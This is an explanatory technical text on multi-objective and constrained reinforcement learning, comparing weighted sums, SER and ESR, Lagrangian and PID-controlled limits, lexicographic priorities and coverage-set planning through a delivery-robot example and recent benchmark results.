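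Even on this reading, a single reward cannot express some tasks. Abel and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If all four acceptable policies, one for each direction, are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so a robot that keeps changing direction is optimal too. The same problem arises with two states and two actions if the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. A Markov reward also cannot make a random policy the only optimal one, as Skalse and Abate illustrate with playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

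The case for ranking all policies is that training rarely finds the best one. Skalse and Abate argue that in a complex task, such as controlling a robot, the reward must therefore correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. An agent given only the best route doesn't learn that walking into the fire is worse than standing still. A reward that subtracts one point for every departure from the best policy has this defect, because it penalises harmless and dangerous detours equally.

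Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. For example, the instruction "always be able to return to the start" depends on which states have a way back. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer could list those states by hand, but the list would be laborious to make and would be wrong in a different building.

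Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a very strict test. One wrongly ordered pair of bad policies makes a task inexpressible, even if the agent would behave perfectly well in practice. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose by using the best available scalar reward when no exact one exists, which may matter more to an engineer than whether an exact one exists.

Abel and colleagues offer some evidence on how common the problem is. Their algorithm takes a task and a fully known environment and, in polynomial time, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They then drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More became expressible when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but did not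 have to be equally good. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived examples, though random sets of policies may have little in common with tasks people want done.

### Averaging first or applying the utility function first

The owner who uses the lower of the two scores can apply that rule to the average over many deliveries or to each delivery separately. Hayes and colleagues call the value of the first approach the scalarised expected return (SER) and that of the second the expected scalarised return (ESR):

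$$\text{SER} = u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big]$$

The two are equal for a weighted sum, but can differ greatly for other utility functions. With $u$ as the lower of the two scores, the robot's policies come out as follows:

| Policy | Average result | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
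| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best under SER and ties for worst under ESR. SER suits an owner who cares about the fleet's record over a year, and ESR suits a customer who orders one delivery. Hayes and colleagues reported in 2021 that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning used SER, while game theorists mostly used ESR.

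Harsanyi's theorem shows what SER and ESR each give up when the utility function is not a weighted sum. SER breaks the independence axiom, as the owner's reversal between A and B showed. ESR keeps the axiom because it is an ordinary expected utility, but it gives up the assumption that two policies are equally good overall whenever they are equally good on each objective. For example, the coin toss and an imaginary policy that scores (5, 5) on every delivery have the same average speed and average safety, but the ESR is 0 for the coin toss and 5 for the steady policy. Many people would see this as a point in favour of ESR, since the two policies differ for anyone waiting for a single parcel.

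### Adding past rewards to the state

If a delivery is a single decision, ESR is easy to optimise because the engineer can apply $u$ to each result and use the output as the reward. ESR is harder to optimise when the scores build up over several steps.

Suppose a robot makes a delivery along two streets. On the first, the road is clear half the time and the robot earns 5 for speed. Otherwise, traffic makes it crawl and it earns 5 for safety. On the second, it chooses between driving fast for 5 points of speed and driving carefully for 5 points of safety. If it knows only that it is on the second street, it will duplicate the first street's result half the time, and the lower of its two scores will then be 0. Its ESR is 2.5 whether it drives fast, drives carefully or tosses a coin. A robot that remembers the first street's result can choose whichever score is missing, so the lower of its two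 scores is always 5.

An ordinary algorithm fails here because it values the future separately from the past. Let $\mathbf{R}^-$ be the rewards collected so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ those still to come. Hayes and colleagues explain that the Bellman equation breaks down because, for a nonlinear utility function, in general

$$u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+) \neq u(\mathbf{R}^-) + u(\mathbf{R}^+)$$

After a clear first street, the robot has (5, 0), which has a utility of 0. Fast driving adds (5, 0) and careful driving adds (0, 5). Each addition has a utility of 0 by itself, so the two actions look equally useless. But fast driving brings the total to (10, 0), which has a utility of 0, while careful driving brings it to (5, 5), which has a utility of 5.

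The remedy is to make the rewards collected so far part of the state. The state becomes the pair $(s_t, \mathbf{R}^-_t)$, and the new reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r'_t = u(\mathbf{R}^-_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{R}^-_t)$$

When these rewards are added up over a run, everything cancels except the utility of the final total minus the utility at the start, so the expected sum is the ESR apart from a constant. The new reward is a single number that depends only on the enlarged state and the action's result, so the Bellman equation holds again. If the original rewards are discounted, the state must also include the step number, which determines how much the next reward adds to the total. The algorithm must not discount $r'_t$ again.

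A much larger problem is that tracking totals makes planning and learning harder. Castelletti and colleagues' planning method for the simplified reservoir used 156 storage levels. If an engineer also tracks the flood and irrigation totals, rounding each to 100 levels, the number of states rises to 1.56 million, and a third objective would raise it to 156 million. A neural network can avoid storing a table of that size, but it still has to learn how to act in many more situations. Feedback may also come late. If the utility is the lower of the two scores, the two-street robot earns nothing on the first street, whatever happens there.

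A single objective causes similar difficulties if the user dislikes risk. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed reward of 5 with a 50% chance of 11, which is worth 5.5 on average. A cautious user might value each return at its square root, which makes the guaranteed reward worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average. Their second theorem shows that the square root cannot be built into the reward for each step when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any new Markov reward that ranks all trajectories in the same order as the old one must have a total return equal to the old return multiplied by a positive constant and shifted.

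An example with three actions that pay 0, 0.4 and 1 shows why. An agent can time the first and last actions so that the last one gets exactly 40% of the total discounted time. This earns the same return as taking the middle action forever. The new reward must preserve that tie, so its value for the middle action must be 40% of the way from its value for the first action to its value for the last. The same argument applies to any action that pays between 0 and 1, so the new reward must be a linear function of the old one.

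This theorem challenges Silver and his co-authors' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, but doesn't quite refute it, because the theorem holds the states fixed and considers every conceivable trajectory. Skalse and Abate note that a reward can represent any such utility in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals the whole past. Adding past rewards to the state has much the same effect. The agent then maximises one scalar reward, as Silver and his co-authors could fairly say, though Vamplew and colleagues could reply with equal fairness that an agent with several objectives must still observe each one separately to keep the totals.

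Memory does not rescue SER in the same way, because no single run contains the average. Even if the reward depends on the full history, a coin toss between A and C earns the average of what A and C earn, and so can't rank above both. Skalse and Abate suggest optimising the utility of the averages directly instead: estimate each objective's value, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises $u$ fastest. This needs a smooth utility function, so they propose a smooth version of max-min:

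$$\frac{\sum_i J_i\, e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the result comes to the lowest value. The paper does not test the method, and the formula can give a worse policy a higher score. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy with values (5, 0) scores about 0.03 and one with (10, 0) scores about 0.0005, so an agent could raise its score by becoming slower without becoming safer.

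Engineers can also specify tasks in other ways, such as with logical formulas or with machines that change the reward as the agent completes each stage. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of these approaches by the policy rankings that each can produce. Several can express tasks that the others can't. A few can express everything that the approaches below them in the comparison can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those few can be optimised in general with a manageable amount of computation.

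## Limits and priorities in place of weights

An owner may find it easier to set a minimum level of safety for the delivery robot, or to give safety priority over speed, than to choose a weight for each. No single reward ranks every policy the way these instructions do, so agents need other methods to follow them.

### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP keeps one objective as the reward to maximise and treats the others as costs, each with a limit. With a single cost, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

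$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward, $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost and $d$ is the limit. When higher scores are better, as with the robot's safety, the limit becomes a minimum.

Suppose the owner wants the fastest robot whose average safety is at least 4. The policies are still A, with (speed, safety) = (10, 0), B with (4, 4) and C with (0, 10). A robot that follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise averages $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$. Its average safety is at least 4 when $p$ is at most 0.6, so the best mixture is 60% A and 40% C, which averages (6, 4). B also meets the limit, but its speed is only 4.

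### A price that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on the constrained objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^\pi_{\text{speed}} + \lambda\,\big(V^\pi_{\text{safety}} - 4\big)$$

At any fixed price this is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speed and $\lambda$ on safety, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise it. The difference is that nobody has to choose the weight. After each round of training, the program measures the average safety and updates the price with a step size $\eta$:

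$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(4 - V^\pi_{\text{safety}})\big)$$

The price rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

At price $\lambda$, speed plus $\lambda$ times safety comes to 10 for A, $10\lambda$ for C and $4 + 4\lambda$ for B. A is therefore best below a price of 1 and C above it. B is never best. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting price of 0, training goes as follows:

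| Round | Price | Best policy | Safety | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | C | 10 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | A (tied with C) | 0 | +0.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | C | 10 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | A | 0 | +0.4 |

Round 9 would repeat round 4. Over the five rounds of the cycle, the price averages 1 and the robot follows A three times and C twice, which is the 60/40 mixture. With smaller steps, the price stays closer to 1.

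We can also find $\lambda$ directly by minimizing the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches. That value is $10 - 4\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $6\lambda$ when it is above 1, so its minimum is 6, at $\lambda = 1$. This minimum equals the best speed within the limit whenever policies may be random and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. If the robot may use only one of the three policies, the best speed within the limit is B's 4, which is below the minimum of 6. No value of $\lambda$ then makes B the policy with the highest $L$.

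The final Lagrange multiplier shows the owner how much speed the robot gives up for each unit of safety required. Lowering the minimum from 4 to 3 would allow a mixture that averages (7, 3), so giving up one unit of safety gains one unit of speed. The method also removes part of the problem with units. If the robot's maker records speed in a unit ten times smaller, the multiplier settles at 10 instead of 1 and the robot behaves as before, whereas with a fixed weight its behaviour would have changed.

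Neural networks learn in small steps, and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward, affects how likely each action becomes. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an action whose reward and cost are 3 and 0.8 above the policy's averages. With a multiplier of 2, the net advantage is $3 - 2 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, so training makes the action more likely. With a multiplier above 3.75, training would make it less likely. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses the same kind of multiplier to limit harmful answers.

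### Limits on the average and limits on each run

The best mixture meets the limit on average, but 60% of its deliveries have a safety score of 0. An owner who needs a score of at least 4 every time can use only B or C, and B is faster.

Which kind of limit is right depends on the harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* asks its readers to choose between them for collisions and for a budget of average delay. An average suits the delay, but a safe trip does not make up for a collision. A limit on every step can take the form

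$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $h$ measures how far the state $x_t$ is from danger and $\eta$ is now the largest fraction of that margin the agent may lose in one step. With a margin of 0.5 and $\eta = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least 0.4.

Some systems enforce such rules with a separate program that overrides the agent. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares this approach with a Lagrangian penalty on controllers that try to leave long intervals between samples. The override looked one step ahead and blocked actions that would break the rule, so there were no violations. With the penalty, the best saved version of the quadrotor controller broke the rule up to 35.4% of the time, and the final version did so 59.35% of the time. The final version of the pendulum controller broke it 43.49% of the time, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points between training runs, which suggests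 that the penalty enforced the rule in some runs and failed almost completely in others. The override also led to longer intervals between samples, but it can guarantee compliance only if it predicts the next state reliably.

### Why the price and the policy oscillate

The table above shows a drawback of the Lagrangian method. The robot follows C if the engineer stops after round 7, but follows A, with no safety, if they stop one round later. A neural network can change its policy gradually and could in principle hold a 60/40 mixture, but it tends to overshoot.

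To see why, let $p$ be the robot's probability of following A, and let both $p$ and the price change continuously. The safety shortfall is $4 - 10(1-p) = 10p - 6$. If $p$ follows the slope of $L$ and the price follows the shortfall at rate $\alpha$, then

$$\dot p = 10 - 10\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(10p - 6)$$

where a dot means the rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

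$$\ddot p = -100\,\alpha\,(p - 0.6)$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with no friction, so the probability swings around 0.6 forever. The multiplier rises for as long as safety is below 4, so it peaks just as safety gets back to 4. By then it is too high, and the robot overshoots towards C.

Stooke and colleagues give the general version of this equation, which John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. Its friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and the robot has none because both are straight lines in $p$. Stooke and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, whose cost and price rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary price depends only on the sum of past violations, so they add a term proportional to the current violation, with strength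 $\beta$. The robot's equation becomes

$$\ddot p = -100\,\alpha\,(p - 0.6) - 100\,\beta\,\dot p$$

The new term damps the swings until they die out. Another term responds to how fast the violation is growing, so the penalty can rise before the agent breaks the limit. The three terms make up a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the kind found in many thermostats.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a different Lagrange multiplier for each state. Using a network this way makes oscillation worse, partly because it can also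 assign high multipliers to safe states near a hazard.

Oscillation also matters because the agent breaks the limit while it learns. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence rely on the penalty for breaking the limit (the Lagrange multiplier) changing more slowly than the policy, so an agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings.

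Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Each update changes the policy only slightly, because a bound on how much two nearby policies can differ in return can then be used to predict the update's effect on cost. If an update would break the limit, the algorithm projects the policy back to the permitted side, then shortens the step until the update is acceptable. Starting from C, it would raise the probability of A a little at a time and stop near 60%. The guarantee is approximate, and the search for a step length is slow. Stooke and colleagues, who include Achiam, report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for testing such methods, later found that Lagrangian methods oscillated more than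 those based on projection.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the owner asks for an average safety of 12, the robot can't comply because even C scores only 10. The shortfall is always at least 2, so the penalty per point of shortfall keeps rising by at least 0.2 every round. Speed soon counts for almost nothing, and the robot stays with C.

Engineers often cap the multiplier to prevent this, but the cap can turn a limit back into a weight. With a cap of 0.9 and the original minimum of 4, the robot would always follow A, with a safety score of 0, even though a mixture would meet the minimum.

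### Results in 2026

The most thorough recent comparison is *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark has eight simulated tasks, such as steering around hazards or walking under a speed limit, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, without any limit, and seven methods that take cost into account. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting. They counted a method as safe in a setting if its final policy had an average cost below 25 per episode, and the safe method with the highest reward as the winner.

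| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe (% of 24 settings) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward, with a weight of 1 | 50 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a price | 96 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a price with a PID controller | 79 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 25 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty step by step while the limit is broken | 71 | 8 |
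| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 83 | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit and cuts cost when not | 58 | 3 |

PPOCost uses a fixed penalty weight of 1, while PPOLag adjusts its weight. In the easiest version of a task where a humanoid must keep under a speed limit, the fixed weight was stricter than necessary and brought the cost down to 1.0. In the easiest version of a block-pushing task, the same weight was far too weak and left the cost at 150.8. PPOLag's costs were 12.0 and 17.6, with slightly more reward than PPOCost on the first task and about the same on the second. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots controlled by vision-language models, explains that under a fixed penalty, an action sequence that earns enough reward can still be preferred however far it exceeds the cost limit.

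A limit need not reduce reward much. In the easiest navigation task, PPOLag earned a reward of 34.3 with a cost of 24.9, while unrestricted PPO earned 36.6 with a cost of 100.4. In the hardest version, however, PPOLag stayed safe but earned only 7.0, while P3O was also safe and earned 56.0. PPOLag's record of 96% therefore partly reflects caution that the limit did not require. The older *Safety-Gymnasium* results show a similar tradeoff. On speed-limit tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

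The percentages can exaggerate differences in safety. PPOPID failed four of the eight settings at the middle level, but its costs there were between 25.2 and 26.5, while unrestricted PPO's cost on one task was 1,153. The rankings by reward are also fragile. Reducing a general PPO setting that controls how far the policy can move in an update raised PPOLag's reward on the easiest block-pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2 and left its cost almost unchanged. FOCOPS, which had been well ahead on that task, scored about 50 in the same series of tests. Much of the difference between methods may therefore come from tuning rather than from how they handle limits.

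PPOSauté's poor record suggests that adding past results to the state can work badly in practice, even though it works well in theory. On the navigation task, one discount setting gave a cost of 99.8 and another gave a reward of −0.6. However, the method aims to keep every run within budget, while the benchmark scores averages.

Final scores also leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked these for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest version of each task. On two of the tasks, none of the four methods broke the limit at any point. P3O, which had the most wins, broke it most on all but one of the remaining tasks. On the humanoid speed task, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. PPOPID broke the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either broke it, as its designers intended.

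Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPOLag. Tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased reward. This pattern is normal, because an agent first gives up the sources of cost that earn the least reward. An owner who sets a limit without trying several values won't know how much reward would change if the limit were slightly tighter or looser.

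### Putting objectives in order of priority

A lexicographic method needs only a ranking of the objectives. It finds the policies that do best on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early reinforcement learning version in 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to modern algorithms.

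In their simplest version, the agent keeps a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective $i$ of how well action $a$ will turn out in state $s$. It starts with all actions, $\Delta_0$, and filters them one objective at a time:

$$\Delta_i = \big\{a \in \Delta_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \big\}$$

The tolerance $\tau$, also called slack, lets near-ties through. The method of 1998 is the case $\tau = 0$.

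If safety comes first with no slack, the delivery robot picks C. It would still pick C if A's speed were a million or B's safety were 9.99. Few owners have preferences that extreme. If the owner regards any safety score of 4 or more as good enough, B and C tie on safety, and the robot picks B because it is faster. A priority with such a threshold is the same as a limit.

Skalse and colleagues' version for neural networks relies on the same connection. It optimises the first objective, records the level reached, and then optimises the second, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the first within $\tau$ of that level. Because the limit is found during training, this helps when nobody knows how safe a policy can be. An owner can ask for "as safe as possible" without the risk of setting a limit that no policy can meet.

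Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with constrained algorithms on three simulated tasks. In a grid with unsafe squares, two of their methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as the best constrained algorithms. A third was the safest but earned no reward. In a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but the lexicographic methods learned to reach the destination more often. They call this failing gracefully, though an owner who put safety first might prefer a car that didn't move.

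### Slack is a trade-off set by hand

Without slack, lower-priority objectives hardly ever affect the choice, because two policies almost never tie exactly on a higher one. Values are real numbers, and a learning agent has only noisy estimates of them. Suppose two routes are equally safe and one is much faster. If the agent estimates their safety at 10.01 and 9.98, a method without slack takes the first route, even if it is slower.

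Slack solves this problem, but someone has to choose how much to allow. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds the true lexicographic optimum if the slack is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which is generally unknown beforehand. A larger slack gives up some of the first objective for the second. If the robot may mix policies, a slack of 1 on safety leads to 10% A and 90% C, which averages (1, 9), and a slack of 6 leads to (6, 4), so each unit of slack adds one unit of speed.

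Adding a policy can change which existing policies a slack allows, because slack is measured from the best score. With C's safety score of 10 as the best, a slack of 6 allows B, as does a threshold of 4. If the maker adds a policy with a safety score of 12, the slack now requires at least 6 and excludes B, but the threshold still allows it.

Small allowances can also add up. Skalse and colleagues show that a slack of $\tau$ at each step can reduce the value of the first objective by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ over a whole run, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a charging point one step away, its second objective is to save energy, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Waiting one step saves energy and reduces the value of the goal from 10 to 9.9, which is within a slack of 0.1, so the robot waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never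 reaches the charging point and loses the full 10 points, the maximum loss under the formula. A relative slack of 1% leads to the same result. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this failure for both kinds of slack.

Newer methods still need someone to set slacks or thresholds. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans routes by the worst single cost along the way and then by total costs. Ties should be more common under this ordering, since all routes through the same dangerous junction can share its cost as their worst, but the algorithm still includes a slack. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts a neural network in the direction that most helps the lowest-priority objective, after removing any part of the change that would push a higher-priority objective past its threshold.

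### A priority order that a formula reverses

Some designers try to put a priority order into a single number, which is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, trains a language model to write research proposals. Another model marks each proposal as passing or failing nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and method. The other four, layout, writing, innovation and length, are secondary. The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with secondary criteria counting only once a proposal has satisfied the primary ones. If $P$ is the number of primary criteria that a proposal meets and $S$ the number of secondary ones, the printed formula is

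$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The secondary criteria therefore count only when the proposal has failed at least two primary ones, which is the reverse of the stated order.

| Primary criteria met (of 5) | Secondary criteria met (of 4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

A perfect proposal earns 5, the same as one that fails four of the five primary criteria but meets all the secondary ones. The highest reward, 7, goes to a proposal with two primary failures. If the model corrects one of those failures, the reward falls to 4.

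The trained model still improved. Its proposals met an average of about 1.5 primary criteria before feedback and 3.2 after one round, compared with about 1.1 and 2.7 for the original model. At these levels the formula mostly counts all nine criteria equally, so the model probably encountered the reversal only occasionally. The results therefore can't show that a priority order worked. The paper attributes the model's weak scores for innovation and length to the priority given to scientific rigour, but for most proposals the formula gave these criteria the same weight as the rest.

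A reward of $5P + S$ would rank individual proposals as intended, because meeting one more primary criterion would always outweigh meeting all four secondary ones. Like any weighted sum, it would still not give the primary criteria strict priority on average, since a large enough gain in the average of $S$ could make up for a small loss in the average of $P$.

### What a weight, a limit and a rank ask of the owner

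The three kinds of instruction need different knowledge and can lead the robot to very different behaviour:

| Instruction | Result if the robot may mix policies | Result if it must use one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.49 on speed | C: (0, 10) | C: (0, 10) |
| Weight of 0.51 on speed | A: (10, 0) | A: (10, 0) |
| Average safety at least 4 | 60% A, 40% C: (6, 4) | B: (4, 4) |
| Average safety at least 4.1 | 59% A, 41% C: (5.9, 4.1) | C: (0, 10) |
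| Safety first, no slack | C: (0, 10) | C: (0, 10) |
| Safety first, slack of 1 | 10% A, 90% C: (1, 9) | C: (0, 10) |

An owner can set a limit by choosing a level of safety, in units they may already use, without choosing the exchange rate between speed and safety that a weight requires. Tomilin and colleagues argue that this relieves the designer of the burden of balancing the objectives, but it does so only partly, because the owner still needs some idea of what is achievable. On two of the easiest tasks in their benchmark, unrestricted PPO already had a cost below the limit of 25, so the limit didn't restrict anything.

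If the robot can mix policies, a small change in the limit changes its behaviour only slightly, while a small change in the weight can reverse it. Without mixing, a small change in the limit can also make the behaviour jump, as the change from 4 to 4.1 shows. A limit also implies that the owner would give up any amount of speed to raise average safety from 3.9 to 4, but none to raise it from 4 to 9. This makes sense for a legal limit, but less so for a number somebody chose because it was round.

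Ranking objectives seems to require the least from an owner, since anyone can say that safety matters more than speed, but it also requires a slack that is as hard to choose as a weight. Without slack, a tiny gain in safety would justify any loss of speed, which the owner probably doesn't intend. Any of these numbers would be easier to choose if the owner could see the available combinations of speed and safety.

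## Planning for many trade-offs with a known model

A planner can show the owner of the delivery robot which combinations of speed and safety are available. It uses a model of the task to compute a set of policies that covers every preference the owner might have, and the owner then picks a policy from the set.

### Which policies the planner has to keep

How small the set can be depends on the owner's utility function and on whether a policy may choose at random. If the utility function is a weighted sum with unknown weights, a convex coverage set is enough. Such a set contains only policies that are best for some weights, and it satisfies

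$$\forall \mathbf{w}\ \ \exists \pi \in \mathrm{CCS}\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. For the robot's policies A, with (speed, safety) = (10, 0), B with (4, 4) and C with (0, 10), the set is A and C. Every coin toss between A and C ties with them at equal weights, so infinitely many policies are best for some weights, but the set can leave the coin tosses out. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite convex coverage set always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

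If the planner knows only that more of each objective is better, the answer depends on randomness:

| Utility function | May policies be random? | What the planner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Either | Convex coverage set |
| Any increasing function of the averages | Yes | Convex coverage set, whose members the owner can mix |
| Any increasing function of the averages | No | Pareto coverage set |

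A Pareto coverage set contains one policy for each value vector on the Pareto front, so for the robot the set is A, B and C. Researchers usually aim for the whole front, but Roijers and colleagues point out that only the case in the last row of the table requires it.

An owner who mixes policies should mix ones that are adjacent on the front. If B scored (6, 6), a mixture of 70% A and 30% C would average (7, 3), while an even mixture of A and B would average (8, 3), which is faster and just as safe.

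The table applies to an owner who cares about averages. A planner that allows random policies would discard the original B, even though B is the best choice for an owner who judges each delivery by its lower score. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) addresses this problem with solution sets based on the whole distribution of a policy's results instead of the average.

### Convex hull value iteration

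Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP with one reward. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and improves the guesses using the Bellman equation. Each update of a state's value, called a backup, adds the immediate reward for each action to the discounted value of the next state and keeps the highest total.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, replaced the single number with a set of value vectors. Their backup is

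$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\ \mathrm{hull}\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the set of value vectors that the agent can obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The union gathers the vectors for every action in the next state, and "hull" keeps only those that are best for some weights.

Suppose the robot must drive down one street before it chooses among A, B and C. The main road earns (2, 0) and a side street earns (0, 1), and the discount factor is 0.9. The hull operation first removes B. Discounting turns the other two vectors into (9, 0) and (0, 9), and adding the reward for each street gives four plans:

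| Plan | Value vector | Weights on speed for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, then C | (0, 10) | 0 to 1/3 |
| Main road, then C | (2, 9) | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Main road, then A | (11, 0) | 1/2 to 1 |
| Side street, then A | (9, 1) | None |

The next backup would drop the last plan and pass the other three to earlier states. If an action can lead to several states, the algorithm weights each state's vectors by the probability of reaching that state. It then adds one vector from each state, in every combination, because the agent can follow a different plan in each state. Finally, it removes the useless sums.

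Barrett and Narayanan prove that the method is correct by fixing the weights. If we take only the member of each set that is best for those weights, the backup becomes ordinary value iteration. This holds for any choice of weights, so the algorithm solves the problem for all of them at once.

They tested it on a grid with two resources for an agent to bring home and two enemy squares, each with a 10% chance of an attack that makes the agent lose its load. Each of six policies was best for some choice of positive weights. One fetched both resources by going through both enemy squares, and another fetched a single resource by a route that avoided them.

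The sets make each backup take more computation. With $n$ vectors in a set and $d$ objectives, a simple implementation multiplies the work by up to about $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$, where $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$ is $d/2$ rounded down. For sets of six vectors, the factor is about 1,300 with four objectives and 47,000 with six. Barrett and Narayanan expect the extra computation to be acceptable for up to about five objectives, which covers most problems studied. In the worst case, however, every deterministic policy is best for some weights, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

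### Optimistic linear support

A planner can also run the ordinary algorithm unchanged several times with different weights. There are infinitely many weights, and an evenly spaced grid can miss a policy that is best only between two grid points. Optimistic linear support chooses the weights so that a finite number of runs is enough. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) explains the method and extends it to approximate solvers.

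With two objectives, the method begins at the two extreme weights. For the robot, a weight of 1 on speed gives A and a weight of 0 gives C. Both policies score 5 at a weight of $w = 0.5$ on speed. This is a corner weight, meaning a weight at which the best known policies tie. The planner runs the solver there and finds that no policy scores above 5, so it stops. It has found the complete convex coverage set, which does not include B, in three runs.

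If B scored (6, 6), the third run would find it:

| Run | Weight on speed | Best score already known | Best score found | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 10 | A |
| 2 | 0 | None | 10 | C |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | None |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | None |

The new corners are at 0.4, where B ties with C, and at 0.6, where B ties with A. Neither run improves on the known score, so the set is complete.

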